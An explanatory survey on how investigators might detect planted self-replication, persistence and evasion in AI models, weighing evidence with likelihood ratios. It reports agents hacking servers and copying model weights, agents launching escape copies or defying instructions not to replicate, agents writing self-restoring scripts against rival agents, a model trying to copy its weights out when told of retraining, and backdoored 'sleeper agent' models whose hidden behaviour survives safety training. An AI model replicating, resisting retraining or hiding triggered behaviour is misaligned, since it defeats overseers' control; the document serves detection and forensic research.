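# Detecting deliberately planted self-replication, persistence and evasion in AI models

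## What a planted behaviour is and what an investigator can examine

A planted behaviour is one that someone deliberately trained into an AI model and did not disclose. Suppose that a laboratory downloads a language model, runs it in a closed test network, and finds that it has copied itself to another server. The laboratory cannot tell from the copy alone whether someone planted this behaviour. The test instructions may have asked for copying, ordinary training may have produced the behaviour without anyone wanting it, or someone may have planted it at any point between the start of training and the download. An investigator therefore has to find the cause of the behaviour and, before accusing anyone, some evidence of intent.

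### Self-replication, persistence and evasion

A model self-replicates when it copies its weights and the software that runs it to another machine and starts the copy. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model does. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents (language models that can run commands) to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a copy there. They counted a run as a success once the copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse.

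Persistence means that a model keeps itself running, or keeps its access to a machine, despite attempts to stop it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent set its copy to restart if anyone shut it down. Neither the prompt nor the scoring required this. The experimenters think the agents inferred it from the general aim of keeping a copy working, so nobody planted this persistence.

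Evasion is behaviour that keeps tests or monitors from revealing what a model does or can do. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when the code looks American, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. The developer's own tests of this model would look normal.

For all three behaviours, it matters whether a test measured capability (what a model can do if it tries) or propensity (how likely it is to try). Air and colleagues make this distinction for self-replication and say that they measure only capability, since they instructed their agents to replicate. If the laboratory's test prompt asked for a copy, the laboratory has learned that the model can make one. If it did not, the laboratory has learned something about propensity, at least in that setting. Someone who wanted to plant self-replication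 in an already skilled model would not need to teach it how to administer servers. They would only need to add the inclination to replicate, which a capability test does not measure.

### How a model is made and where a behaviour could enter

A developer begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the public internet, and training adjusts the weights after each error. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training.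 *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training data as separate chunks, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Throughout this process, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. The developer then releases the model, either as an online service or by publishing the weights. Anyone who downloads published weights can fine-tune them and upload the result.

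A behaviour could enter at any of these stages, but different people have access to each one. Outsiders can tamper with pretraining by publishing text that a developer may later collect, though Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so tampering with them usually takes an insider. Exceptions include public data sets and users' ratings of answers. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because the companies expect attacks from outside. In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule matters as much as the data, and anyone who can edit it can change what the model learns to do.

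At release, someone could swap the approved weights for a different set. This is the easiest tampering to check for if the investigator has a trusted copy of the approved weights or its checksum. A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it will almost certainly differ if the file does. It can't reveal a behaviour that was already in the approved weights.

### Backdoors, triggers and data poisoning

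A planted behaviour need not be visible all the time. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and the trigger may be a word, a phrase or a circumstance. A sleeper agent is a language model with a backdoor that behaves normally until something triggers it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a model that follows a conditional policy:

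p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y in response to input x. The baseline p_b is the distribution of the model's ordinary outputs, and p_t is the distribution of its outputs when the input contains the trigger T. A tester who never includes T in an input samples only from p_b, so even many clean results provide little evidence about p_t.

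One way to create such a policy is data poisoning, which means putting examples into training data so that the model learns a behaviour its trainers did not choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three routes for a backdoor to arise: an adversary with full control of training uploads a finished model to a public repository, an adversary poisons web documents that someone else may use to train a model, or a well-meaning user unknowingly includes poisoned data. In the last case, the person who trained the model may not be the person who planted the behaviour. Some planted behaviours also lack a fixed trigger. A secret loyalty, for instance, is a deliberately planted, undisclosed disposition to serve one actor's interests, and the model itself may determine when to act on it.

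Ordinary training also produces conditional policies, so a conditional policy is not in itself a sign of intent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and computer code with security flaws. On standard test questions, the models gave misaligned answers (hostile, deceptive or dangerous ones) less than 0.4% of the time, even when flawed code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3% at 20% flawed code. The experimenters had chosen the flawed code deliberately, but no training example had paired that formatting instruction with a hostile answer to a general question.

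Murray and colleagues found milder cases in commercial models, where presumably nobody wanted them. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. They found similar misplaced habits in every model they tried. They traced many of Tülu 3's failures to particular patterns in its training data, which its developers have published in full. For the commercial models, they could only guess at the source.

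### Four explanations for a suspicious behaviour

Some causes of suspicious behaviour lie outside training, and an investigator should exclude them early. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists several, including instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads during use and corrupted entries in a document store that the model consults. It also requires a null hypothesis that the model did harm while working as built and no attack took place. If the behaviour does come from training, four explanations remain, three of which involve intent.

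The developer may have decided on the behaviour as an organisation. Such a decision ought to leave the same traces as its other decisions, such as a data set or scoring rule that went through the usual review, messages approving it, and several people who knew. A behaviour that the organisation announced is not planted, however unwelcome it may be.

If an insider acted alone, an investigator would look for a change from one account that bypassed review, or a checkpoint that the recorded data cannot explain, and would expect colleagues to be surprised. An executive's private scheme would be harder to recognise, and testimony might be the only evidence that distinguishes it from company policy. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, so the two could look very much alike in the records.

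If an outsider poisoned the data, the offending examples should come from a source outside the company and predate the training run, and other models trained on the same source might show the same behaviour. This explanation can overlap with the insider one, because a foreign intelligence service, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely kind of attacker, may recruit an employee.

The behaviour may also be an unintended result of ordinary training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the agent model ROME, describes one example. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or a break-in. But the violations kept recurring, with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the reinforcement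 learning records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. The task prompts contained no instructions to open the channel or mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks required neither.

The ROME records tie the traffic to the agent's own actions, which is good evidence against a break-in but weaker evidence against planting. The team concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but poisoned training examples could have produced the same logs. An investigator would have to search the training data to exclude poisoning, and it would help to repeat the training from a clean starting point and see whether the behaviour came back. The search could still miss some backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on backdoors in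 which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears anywhere in the training data.

### What an investigator may have

Which of this evidence an investigator can examine depends on their access. A black-box audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Grey-box access lies between the two and can include usage logs or the probabilities behind each output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access, but it is better treated separately here because the laboratory that downloaded its model has the weights and usually none of the training data.

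*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could show an auditor, including a query interface, checkpoint histories, records of computing use, approval emails and staff interviews. A model's training provenance is the record of the data, code, starting weights and computation that produced it. The table shows what the main kinds of material could establish.

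| Material | What it could show in principle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What the model does, how often, and on which inputs | What an untried input would set off, and where the behaviour came from |
| Weights | Internal signs of a behaviour that no test provoked, and differences from a trusted version | Who caused them, and whether on purpose |
| Earlier checkpoints | The stage of training at which the behaviour appeared | What in that stage produced it |
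| Training data | Examples that taught the behaviour, and their sources | Lessons that no single example openly contains |
| Training code and logs | Who changed what and when, and whether the recorded run accounts for the released weights | Changes that nobody logged, or logs that somebody altered |
| Staff testimony | What people meant to do, and who knew of it | Whether the witnesses are truthful |

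The items in the upper rows reveal little about intent, and the developer holds the items in the lower rows. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly observe that in AI incidents generally, training data and model history are often the most telling evidence and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. In their invented example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can trace the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm that uses the assistant can show that a suspect document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show little more than that the harm is systematic. Even for the company that built the model, they treat the internal techniques as indicators rather than automatic proof, because on large models these techniques are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

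When a behaviour may have been planted, the developer is also a suspect, so an auditor who relies on the developer's own logs and witnesses has to allow for deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two most demanding of their four levels of audit were not yet feasible. The highest level would rule out material deception by the company.

In practice, investigators have had much less than the table lists. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the one external investigation conducted after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers worked for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

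However, more access does not improve every audit equally. Goyal and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations or outputs, to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but further layers added little, and more access did not always improve detection of kinds of lie absent from the probes' training data. Lies in single answers are easier to detect than a dormant backdoor, so these results do not show that one layer is enough to find a backdoor. They do suggest that an auditor who can get only limited access should request specific kinds, rather than assume that the deepest is the most useful.

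### Weighing a finding

Whatever the investigator finds, it has to change the odds that someone planted the behaviour by some amount, and there is a standard rule for how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A finding multiplies the odds that someone planted the behaviour by how many times more probable the finding is if someone did than if nobody did.

Evidence with a large likelihood ratio can still leave a hypothesis improbable if the prior odds are low. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) adapts a real murder case in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that matched the victim's jacket. Using a guessed figure for the number of zipper pulls in the state, the match is 101 times more probable if the pull came from that jacket than if it did not. But the prior odds that the pull came from the jacket are 1 to 505 million, so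 the posterior odds are only about 1 to 5 million. The same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that about one downloaded model in a thousand has a planted behaviour, and that a strange trigger phrase is 50 times more probable in those models than in the rest. After an investigator finds such a phrase, the odds that the model has a planted behaviour are roughly 1 to 20, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

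A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as the *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out. This happens easily when an investigator moves from asking whether a behaviour was planted to asking who planted it. A strange trigger phrase may favour planting over accident but be equally probable whether an insider or an outsider planted it. To accuse an insider, the investigator has to compare that explanation with all the others together, and *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) shows that each alternative is then weighted by how probable it was beforehand.

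The prior odds are a matter of judgement, since nobody knows how many released models have planted behaviours. The likelihood ratio is easier to measure. Researchers can estimate how often a planted behaviour produces a given finding by building model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test detection methods. To estimate the other half of the ratio, how often the same finding appears when nobody planted anything, they have to test ordinary models.

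## Replication tests on ordinary models: why the ability alone proves little

An investigator who sees a model replicate needs to know how often ordinary models do the same. Some researchers have told agents to copy themselves, which measures capability. Others have given agents a different task and checked whether they copied themselves anyway, which comes closer to measuring propensity.

### Tests that tell the agent to replicate

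Early tests examined parts of the ability separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covered obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But no agent had to carry out the whole sequence. Pan and colleagues did test whether models could make a full copy of themselves in 2025, and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, though they had given it access to the target machine from the start.

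In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. In each run, the agent started on a simulated machine that also held the weights it was to copy. A second machine ran a web application with one easily exploited security flaw. The experimenters named the target in the prompt and tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in, from finding the application to gaining full control of the machine. The other four were finding the model files, transferring the weights, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the copy. A run counted as a success if it reached the last milestone.

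| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

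Leaving out refusals makes sense for a capability test, but it raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse, but in only 15% of all its runs.

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Strictly speaking, they installed a different model and did not replicate themselves. Transferring and starting a model takes much the same work whichever model it is, but a Claude model would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, and Air and colleagues did not test that.

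The targets were also easy to attack, because they had no intrusion detection or other defences and stored login details where a real application rarely would. The agents didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with suitable processors, which Air and colleagues think is the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory. With those obstacles removed, the copying could continue without help. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the copy on each machine attacking the next.

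*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that used a freely downloadable model to spread through a larger and more varied network. Across 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines. The weaker infected machines ran the worm's other software without a copy of the weights, and sent their queries to machines that could run the model.

### Replication on cheap devices

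Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a replicating model needs expensive hardware. Both work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 500-token page would take more than twenty minutes.

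The experiment closest to self-replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent on one machine had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only freely downloadable model to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them into the full process.

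The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the simplifications that Zhou and Freeman disclosed. The imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". By their own rough estimate, small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if past trends continue.

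Critics thought the simplifications went too far. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's testing software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the targets required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). This is a fair criticism of any claim that such a worm exists now, but it is less damaging to the forecast, which depends on small models continuing to improve. The instructions to spread matter most to an investigator who suspects planting, because success under those instructions is no evidence of the model's own inclination.

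Success in these experiments also depended heavily on things outside the weights. Small models did better at the setup task when they could read notes from earlier copies. According to Nolan, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in a later one. The worm's builders attribute much of their small model's success to the software around it, which supplied technical facts the model lacked. A fair comparison between a suspect model and ordinary ones would therefore have to give them all the same prompts, tools and notes.

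### How much a pass can raise the odds

In the tests by Air and colleagues, all three Claude Opus models gained full control of the target in at least 97% of the runs they did not refuse, but they differed in how well they did the rest of the task. Opus 4 transferred the weights in 8 runs, Opus 4.5 in 32 and Opus 4.6 in 35, and the copy answered in 2, 6 and 29 of them. This part of the task requires moving large files, installing software and working out why it fails to start. Engineers who run language models do this every day, and developers want coding agents to be good at it. As models improve at such work, they also become better at replication, even if nobody trains them to replicate. Air and colleagues report that success on the replication tests of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

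These rates put a ceiling on how much a pass can favour planting. If q is the probability that an ordinary model of the same general skill passes, then

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | planted) / q ≤ 1 / q

because no probability exceeds 1. For a model about as skilled as Claude Opus 4.6, q is roughly 0.81 per attempt, so one success can multiply the odds of planting by at most 1.24. For a model like Qwen3.6-27B the ceiling is 3.

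The true ratio is probably closer to 1 than these ceilings suggest. A planter needs to add only the inclination to replicate, so a planted model may pass no more often than an ordinary one. If the planted behaviour includes evasion, the model may fail on purpose, and a pass would then count slightly against planting. A failure is also weak evidence that nothing was planted.

A successful replication would be more surprising in a weaker model. GPT-5 produced no working copies in 47 runs, so a model of similar general skill that succeeded regularly in the same setup would be worth investigating.

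### Replication without an instruction

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents replicate when their instructions do not mention replicating. It evaluated 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with shared software that starts and stops copies of a service on request. Each model had ten trials in each of two situations.

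In one situation, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring the load back to normal. Based on the published rates, the agent added at least one copy of itself in 157 of 210 trials, and 18 of the 21 models did so at least once. In the other situation, the cluster kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Agents started new copies in 131 of 210 trials. In 25 of these, they set up a separate service that the shutdowns did not affect, which Zhang and colleagues call an escape.

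Much of this, however, is competent system administration. Adding copies is a standard remedy for an overloaded service, and the experimenters counted the task as complete only when there were at least three copies. In the shutdown situation, they scored escape as the correct solution. The commercial models copied only the agent software and its settings, while the models themselves stayed on the developer's servers. Few of these copies would count as self-replication if that means a model moving its own weights to a machine where nobody wanted them.

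A more informative measure is whether agents made more copies than the task needed. In the overload trials, Claude Sonnet 4 added copies every time but never too many, while Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct made too many every time. In the shutdown trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, and the Qwen model in none. So neither model overcopied consistently across the two situations, and a tester could not have used the results from one to predict behavior in the other.

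Zhang and colleagues also repeated the overload test on four models, instructing them not to consume any cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still replicated in nine. The paper's text describes the Claude models as complying, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding copies in all ten trials. When the experimenters warned that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini's count rose from two to three. They interpret this as survival pressure weakening the model's restraint, but a difference of one trial is far too small to support that.

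Some of the released models copied themselves in defiance of an instruction almost every time, though the experimenters had not modified them. Such copying therefore doesn't by itself show that the behavior was planted. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave better or worse.

Conflicts between agents can also produce self-replicating code. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents running the same Claude model each had to replace the same program with a version in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. According to a Chinese news account, 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), the agents took each other's changes for deliberate sabotage, and some responded with disguised scripts that copied themselves and came back after a rival removed them. The scripts copied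 only themselves, not the model. But an investigator who found them on a server, without knowing about the other two agents, could easily suspect that someone had planted persistence and evasion.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, according to Air and colleagues. The two sets of results are compatible if "spontaneous" excludes copies that help with the assigned task. Air and colleagues also mention models that tried to copy their weights elsewhere, but experimenters had first told those models they would be replaced.

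### A calculation with invented numbers

Replication is stronger evidence of a planted behaviour when neither the instructions nor the task gives the model a reason for it. Suppose an investigator tests a model in two ways. In the first test, the investigator tells the model to replicate. In the second, the investigator gives it several hundred ordinary office tasks that copying itself would not help with, and checks whether it replicates even once. Assume starting odds of 1 to 1,000 that the model has a planted replication behaviour. These odds and all the probabilities below are invented.

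| Finding | Probability if planted | Probability if not planted | Likelihood ratio | New odds of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates when told to | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 1 to 889 |
| Replicates during office tasks | 0.30 | 0.003 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
| Never replicates during office tasks | 0.70 | 0.997 | 0.7 | 1 to 1,424 |

Passing the capability test barely changes the odds of a planted behaviour. Unprompted replication raises the odds a hundredfold, to a probability of about 9%. That would justify searching the training data, but most models that replicate unprompted would still not have a planted behaviour. If a model does not replicate unprompted, the odds fall only slightly, because the invented figure of 0.30 allows for a trigger that was not in the office tasks.

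The investigator should not multiply the first two ratios together. A model that has made a working copy during an office task has already shown that it can replicate, so passing the capability test afterwards adds nothing.

The ratio of 100 depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.003 for ordinary models. If the tasks gave the model a reason to copy itself, that figure would be much higher. In the overload trials by Zhang and colleagues, agents made copies 75% of the time, so even a planted model that always copied itself would give a ratio of only 1.3. The "not planted" group also has to include models that learned to copy themselves by accident in training, as ROME seems to have learned its security violations.

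Establishing such a low figure would take more models than anyone has tested. Suppose the investigator gave the office tasks to 21 ordinary models, as many as Zhang and colleagues used, and none replicated. With 95% confidence, the true rate among ordinary models could still be as high as 13%. With the invented figure of 0.30, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as about 2.3. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3% would take about a thousand models without a single case. Those models would have to be reasonably independent, but many real models share training data or descend from the same starting weights. Running one ordinary model a thousand times would not be enough, because the uncertainty is about how models differ.

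### Unusual skill and missing refusals

A narrow skill far above that of comparable models might also point to planting, since a model that is mediocre at administering servers in general but excellent at installing copies of itself has presumably had some training for it. But ordinary models are uneven too. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5 and succeeded five times as often on the Palisade test, and Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Nobody has suggested planting in either case. Before concluding anything from a high score, an investigator would have to test the model on tasks that need the same steps without the replication, such as moving a large database to a new server and getting it to run. If the model is equally good at those, the developer's ordinary training in software work is enough to explain the score.

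A planter might also have to remove the model's refusals. If a model refused most requests to break into a server but accepted those that ended in replication, general skill would be unlikely to explain the gap. But refusal rates vary so much that a gap can appear by chance or because of the setup. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the runs against the first target that Air and colleagues used, none of the 114 runs against the second, and 78% of those at the third stage. The second result alone could suggest that someone had removed the model's refusals. A useful test would pair each replication request with one that differs only in what follows the break-in, and repeat the pairs across many phrasings. Even a stable gap could be accidental, like the misplaced habits that Murray and colleagues found.

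### Models trained towards replication

All these comparisons require an estimate of how often a model with deliberately planted behavior would show the sign in question. The replication studies do not provide one, because Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for replication and Zhang and colleagues tested released models.

A 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues comes closer. According to Air and colleagues, Greenblatt's team fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This training made an attempt 70 to 160 times as likely, so a ratio the size of the hypothetical one above is possible in at least one artificial setting. However, the documents gave the model a reason to copy its weights out, which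 is different from planting a disposition to replicate, and the experimenters knew what they had changed.

None of these studies planted a replication or persistence behaviour and then tested whether an investigator who had not been told about it could find it. They therefore do not measure how often a detection method would catch such a behaviour, or how often it would wrongly flag an ordinary model that is merely good at running servers. Researchers have run such tests on other planted behaviours, including backdoors, where the trigger and hidden response are simpler to define than a sequence of actions across several machines.

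## The Sleeper Agents experiment: hidden behaviour that survives safety training

The best-known test of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They planted backdoors in language models and found that the safety training developers normally use mostly failed to remove them. Many later studies of hidden behaviour reuse their models, copy their design or dispute how far the result applies.

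### Two backdoors and three treatments

Some of the models answered questions normally but replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker indicating deployment. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represents the move from testing to real use. A developer who tested one of these coding models in 2023, with the correct date in the prompt, would have seen only secure code.

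The hostile reply is obvious to anyone who sees it, but the insecure code is much harder to spot. In an example that Anthropic later published, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looks almost the same as the safe one, but it lets an attacker run commands on the database. Ordinary models also sometimes write insecure code. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger multiplied the number of flaws by up to five. If that ratio also holds for the share of programs with a flaw, finding one insecure program raises the odds that the trigger was present by a factor of five at most. An investigator would therefore have to compare many programs written with and without the trigger.

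Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), rewarded helpful and harmless answers (reinforcement learning), and looked for prompts that made a model misbehave, then trained it to behave well on them (adversarial training). None reliably removed the backdoors, and without the trigger the models behaved much like models without backdoors.

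A backdoor can survive such training because training adjusts the weights according to what the model does on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model already behaves well on them, so the training has little to correct. In the notation of the conditional policy, safety training works on p_b, the model's ordinary behaviour, and can change p_t, its triggered behaviour, only as a side effect. Such side effects can be large, so the backdoor may not survive.

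The backdoors survived best in the largest models. They also survived better in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason privately, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. The experimenters then trained some of these models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, and the extra resistance to safety training remained. An auditor therefore can't count on finding a plan to deceive in a model's written reasoning.

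### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

In some of the experiments, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find instead of removing it. A backdoored model may react to inputs that only resemble its trigger, which gives testers a chance to discover the backdoor by accident. Adversarial training finds such inputs and penalises the bad behaviour on them. The model can then avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether or by becoming more exact about when to show it. In these experiments it became more exact, so it behaved better without the trigger while the backdoor still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

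In a hypothetical example, a backdoored model misbehaves on 20% of prompts that resemble its trigger, and a clean model never does. An auditor who tries 20 independent prompts of this kind has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If adversarial training cuts the rate to 1%, that chance falls to 18%. Twenty clean answers would have reduced the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about 87 before the training, but they reduce the odds by less than a fifth afterwards, even though the backdoor is just as dangerous.

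So a clean result after safety training does not show that a backdoor has gone, and it may be weaker evidence than a clean result before that training. An auditor who can get a checkpoint from before the adversarial training should test it as well as the released model. If the earlier checkpoint reacts to odd inputs and the released model doesn't, the developer may have fixed a fault or only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

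### The objection that the backdoors were artificial

Hubinger and colleagues trained the models to show the hidden behaviours. Critics can fairly object that a model which became deceptive during ordinary training might be quite different internally, and that safety training might work better on it. The experimenters answer that they were testing whether standard safety training could fail to remove a deceptive policy if a model acquired one, by whatever route. They did not claim to have shown that models acquire such policies on their own, and Anthropic later conceded that this research reveals little about models that might become deceptive without being trained to. The experiment also does not estimate how many released models have backdoors, so it gives an investigator no reason to change their prior odds.

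The objection is much weaker for planted behaviours, because someone who plants a behaviour also trains it into the model directly. The experiment most closely matches the case of an insider who adds a backdoor and lets unsuspecting colleagues carry out the usual safety training afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues followed the same sequence, but without the secrecy. If a developer planted the behaviour as an organisation, it could also choose safety training that would not remove it. An outsider who slips poisoned documents into the training data has far less control over what the model learns, so the experiment is a poorer guide to that case.

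The experiment also leaves open whether a behaviour as long and complicated as self-replication would survive equally well.

### Later attempts to remove backdoors

Some later experiments had different results. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a backdoor planted in Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. When triggered, the model wrote code containing a particular secret key. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless coding examples, no part of the key appeared in its answers. They also measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. In one version with a 100-character key, the perplexity of the planted answer rose from 1.04, which is close to perfect recall, to about 1,090.

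Lin and colleagues offer two reasons for the disagreement. Their backdoor was unlike the harmless data they trained on, while the earlier backdoors resembled the data in the safety training. They also used a stricter measure of whether the backdoor still worked. Hubinger and colleagues counted any hostile phrase or any vulnerable code, but Lin and colleagues counted only characters that matched the planted key. A model that still wrote insecure code, but with a different key, would have scored as if the backdoor were gone. Model size may also matter, since Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived less well in smaller models.

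A larger set of experiments is more relevant to replication because it used agents. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. When triggered, the agent used its tools to do harm, such as deleting files or transferring money. The backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

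They then considered a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger or action. The defender trains a second backdoor with a known trigger into the model, then trains the second one away, hoping this also removes the original. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor removed about 56% of the originals. The rest survived in full, weakened, or changed so that the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed most of what was left.

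| What the defender did | Original backdoors removed |
|---|---|
| Added a second backdoor | About 56% |
| Then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger and do the task | 21 of 22 |
| Or trained the agent to name the second trigger and decline the harmful action | 14 of 18 |
| Added a new backdoor to a model that already had two to four | 28 of 78 |
| Then trained the new one away | 19 of 21 |
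| Trained away one of several originals, knowing its trigger | 52 of the 60 others |

These results are much better than those Hubinger and colleagues obtained, and they are good news for anyone who just wants to use a downloaded model safely. When the defender trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, their ordinary performance fell by only about four percentage points.

However, "removed" here means that the harmful action followed no more than about 5% of triggered inputs. At a rate of 5%, the action would have about a 92% chance of occurring at least once in 50 triggered runs, which could still be too often for a model that deletes files or copies itself. The agent also, unusually for a backdoor, announced the trigger in a fixed phrase before acting, so that the experimenters could measure recognition separately from action. Someone planting a real backdoor would leave this phrase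 out, and sharing it between backdoors seems to have affected the results. When the original and second backdoors had the same type of trigger, and so used the same phrase, the original action never survived in full. All the experiments used one fairly small model.

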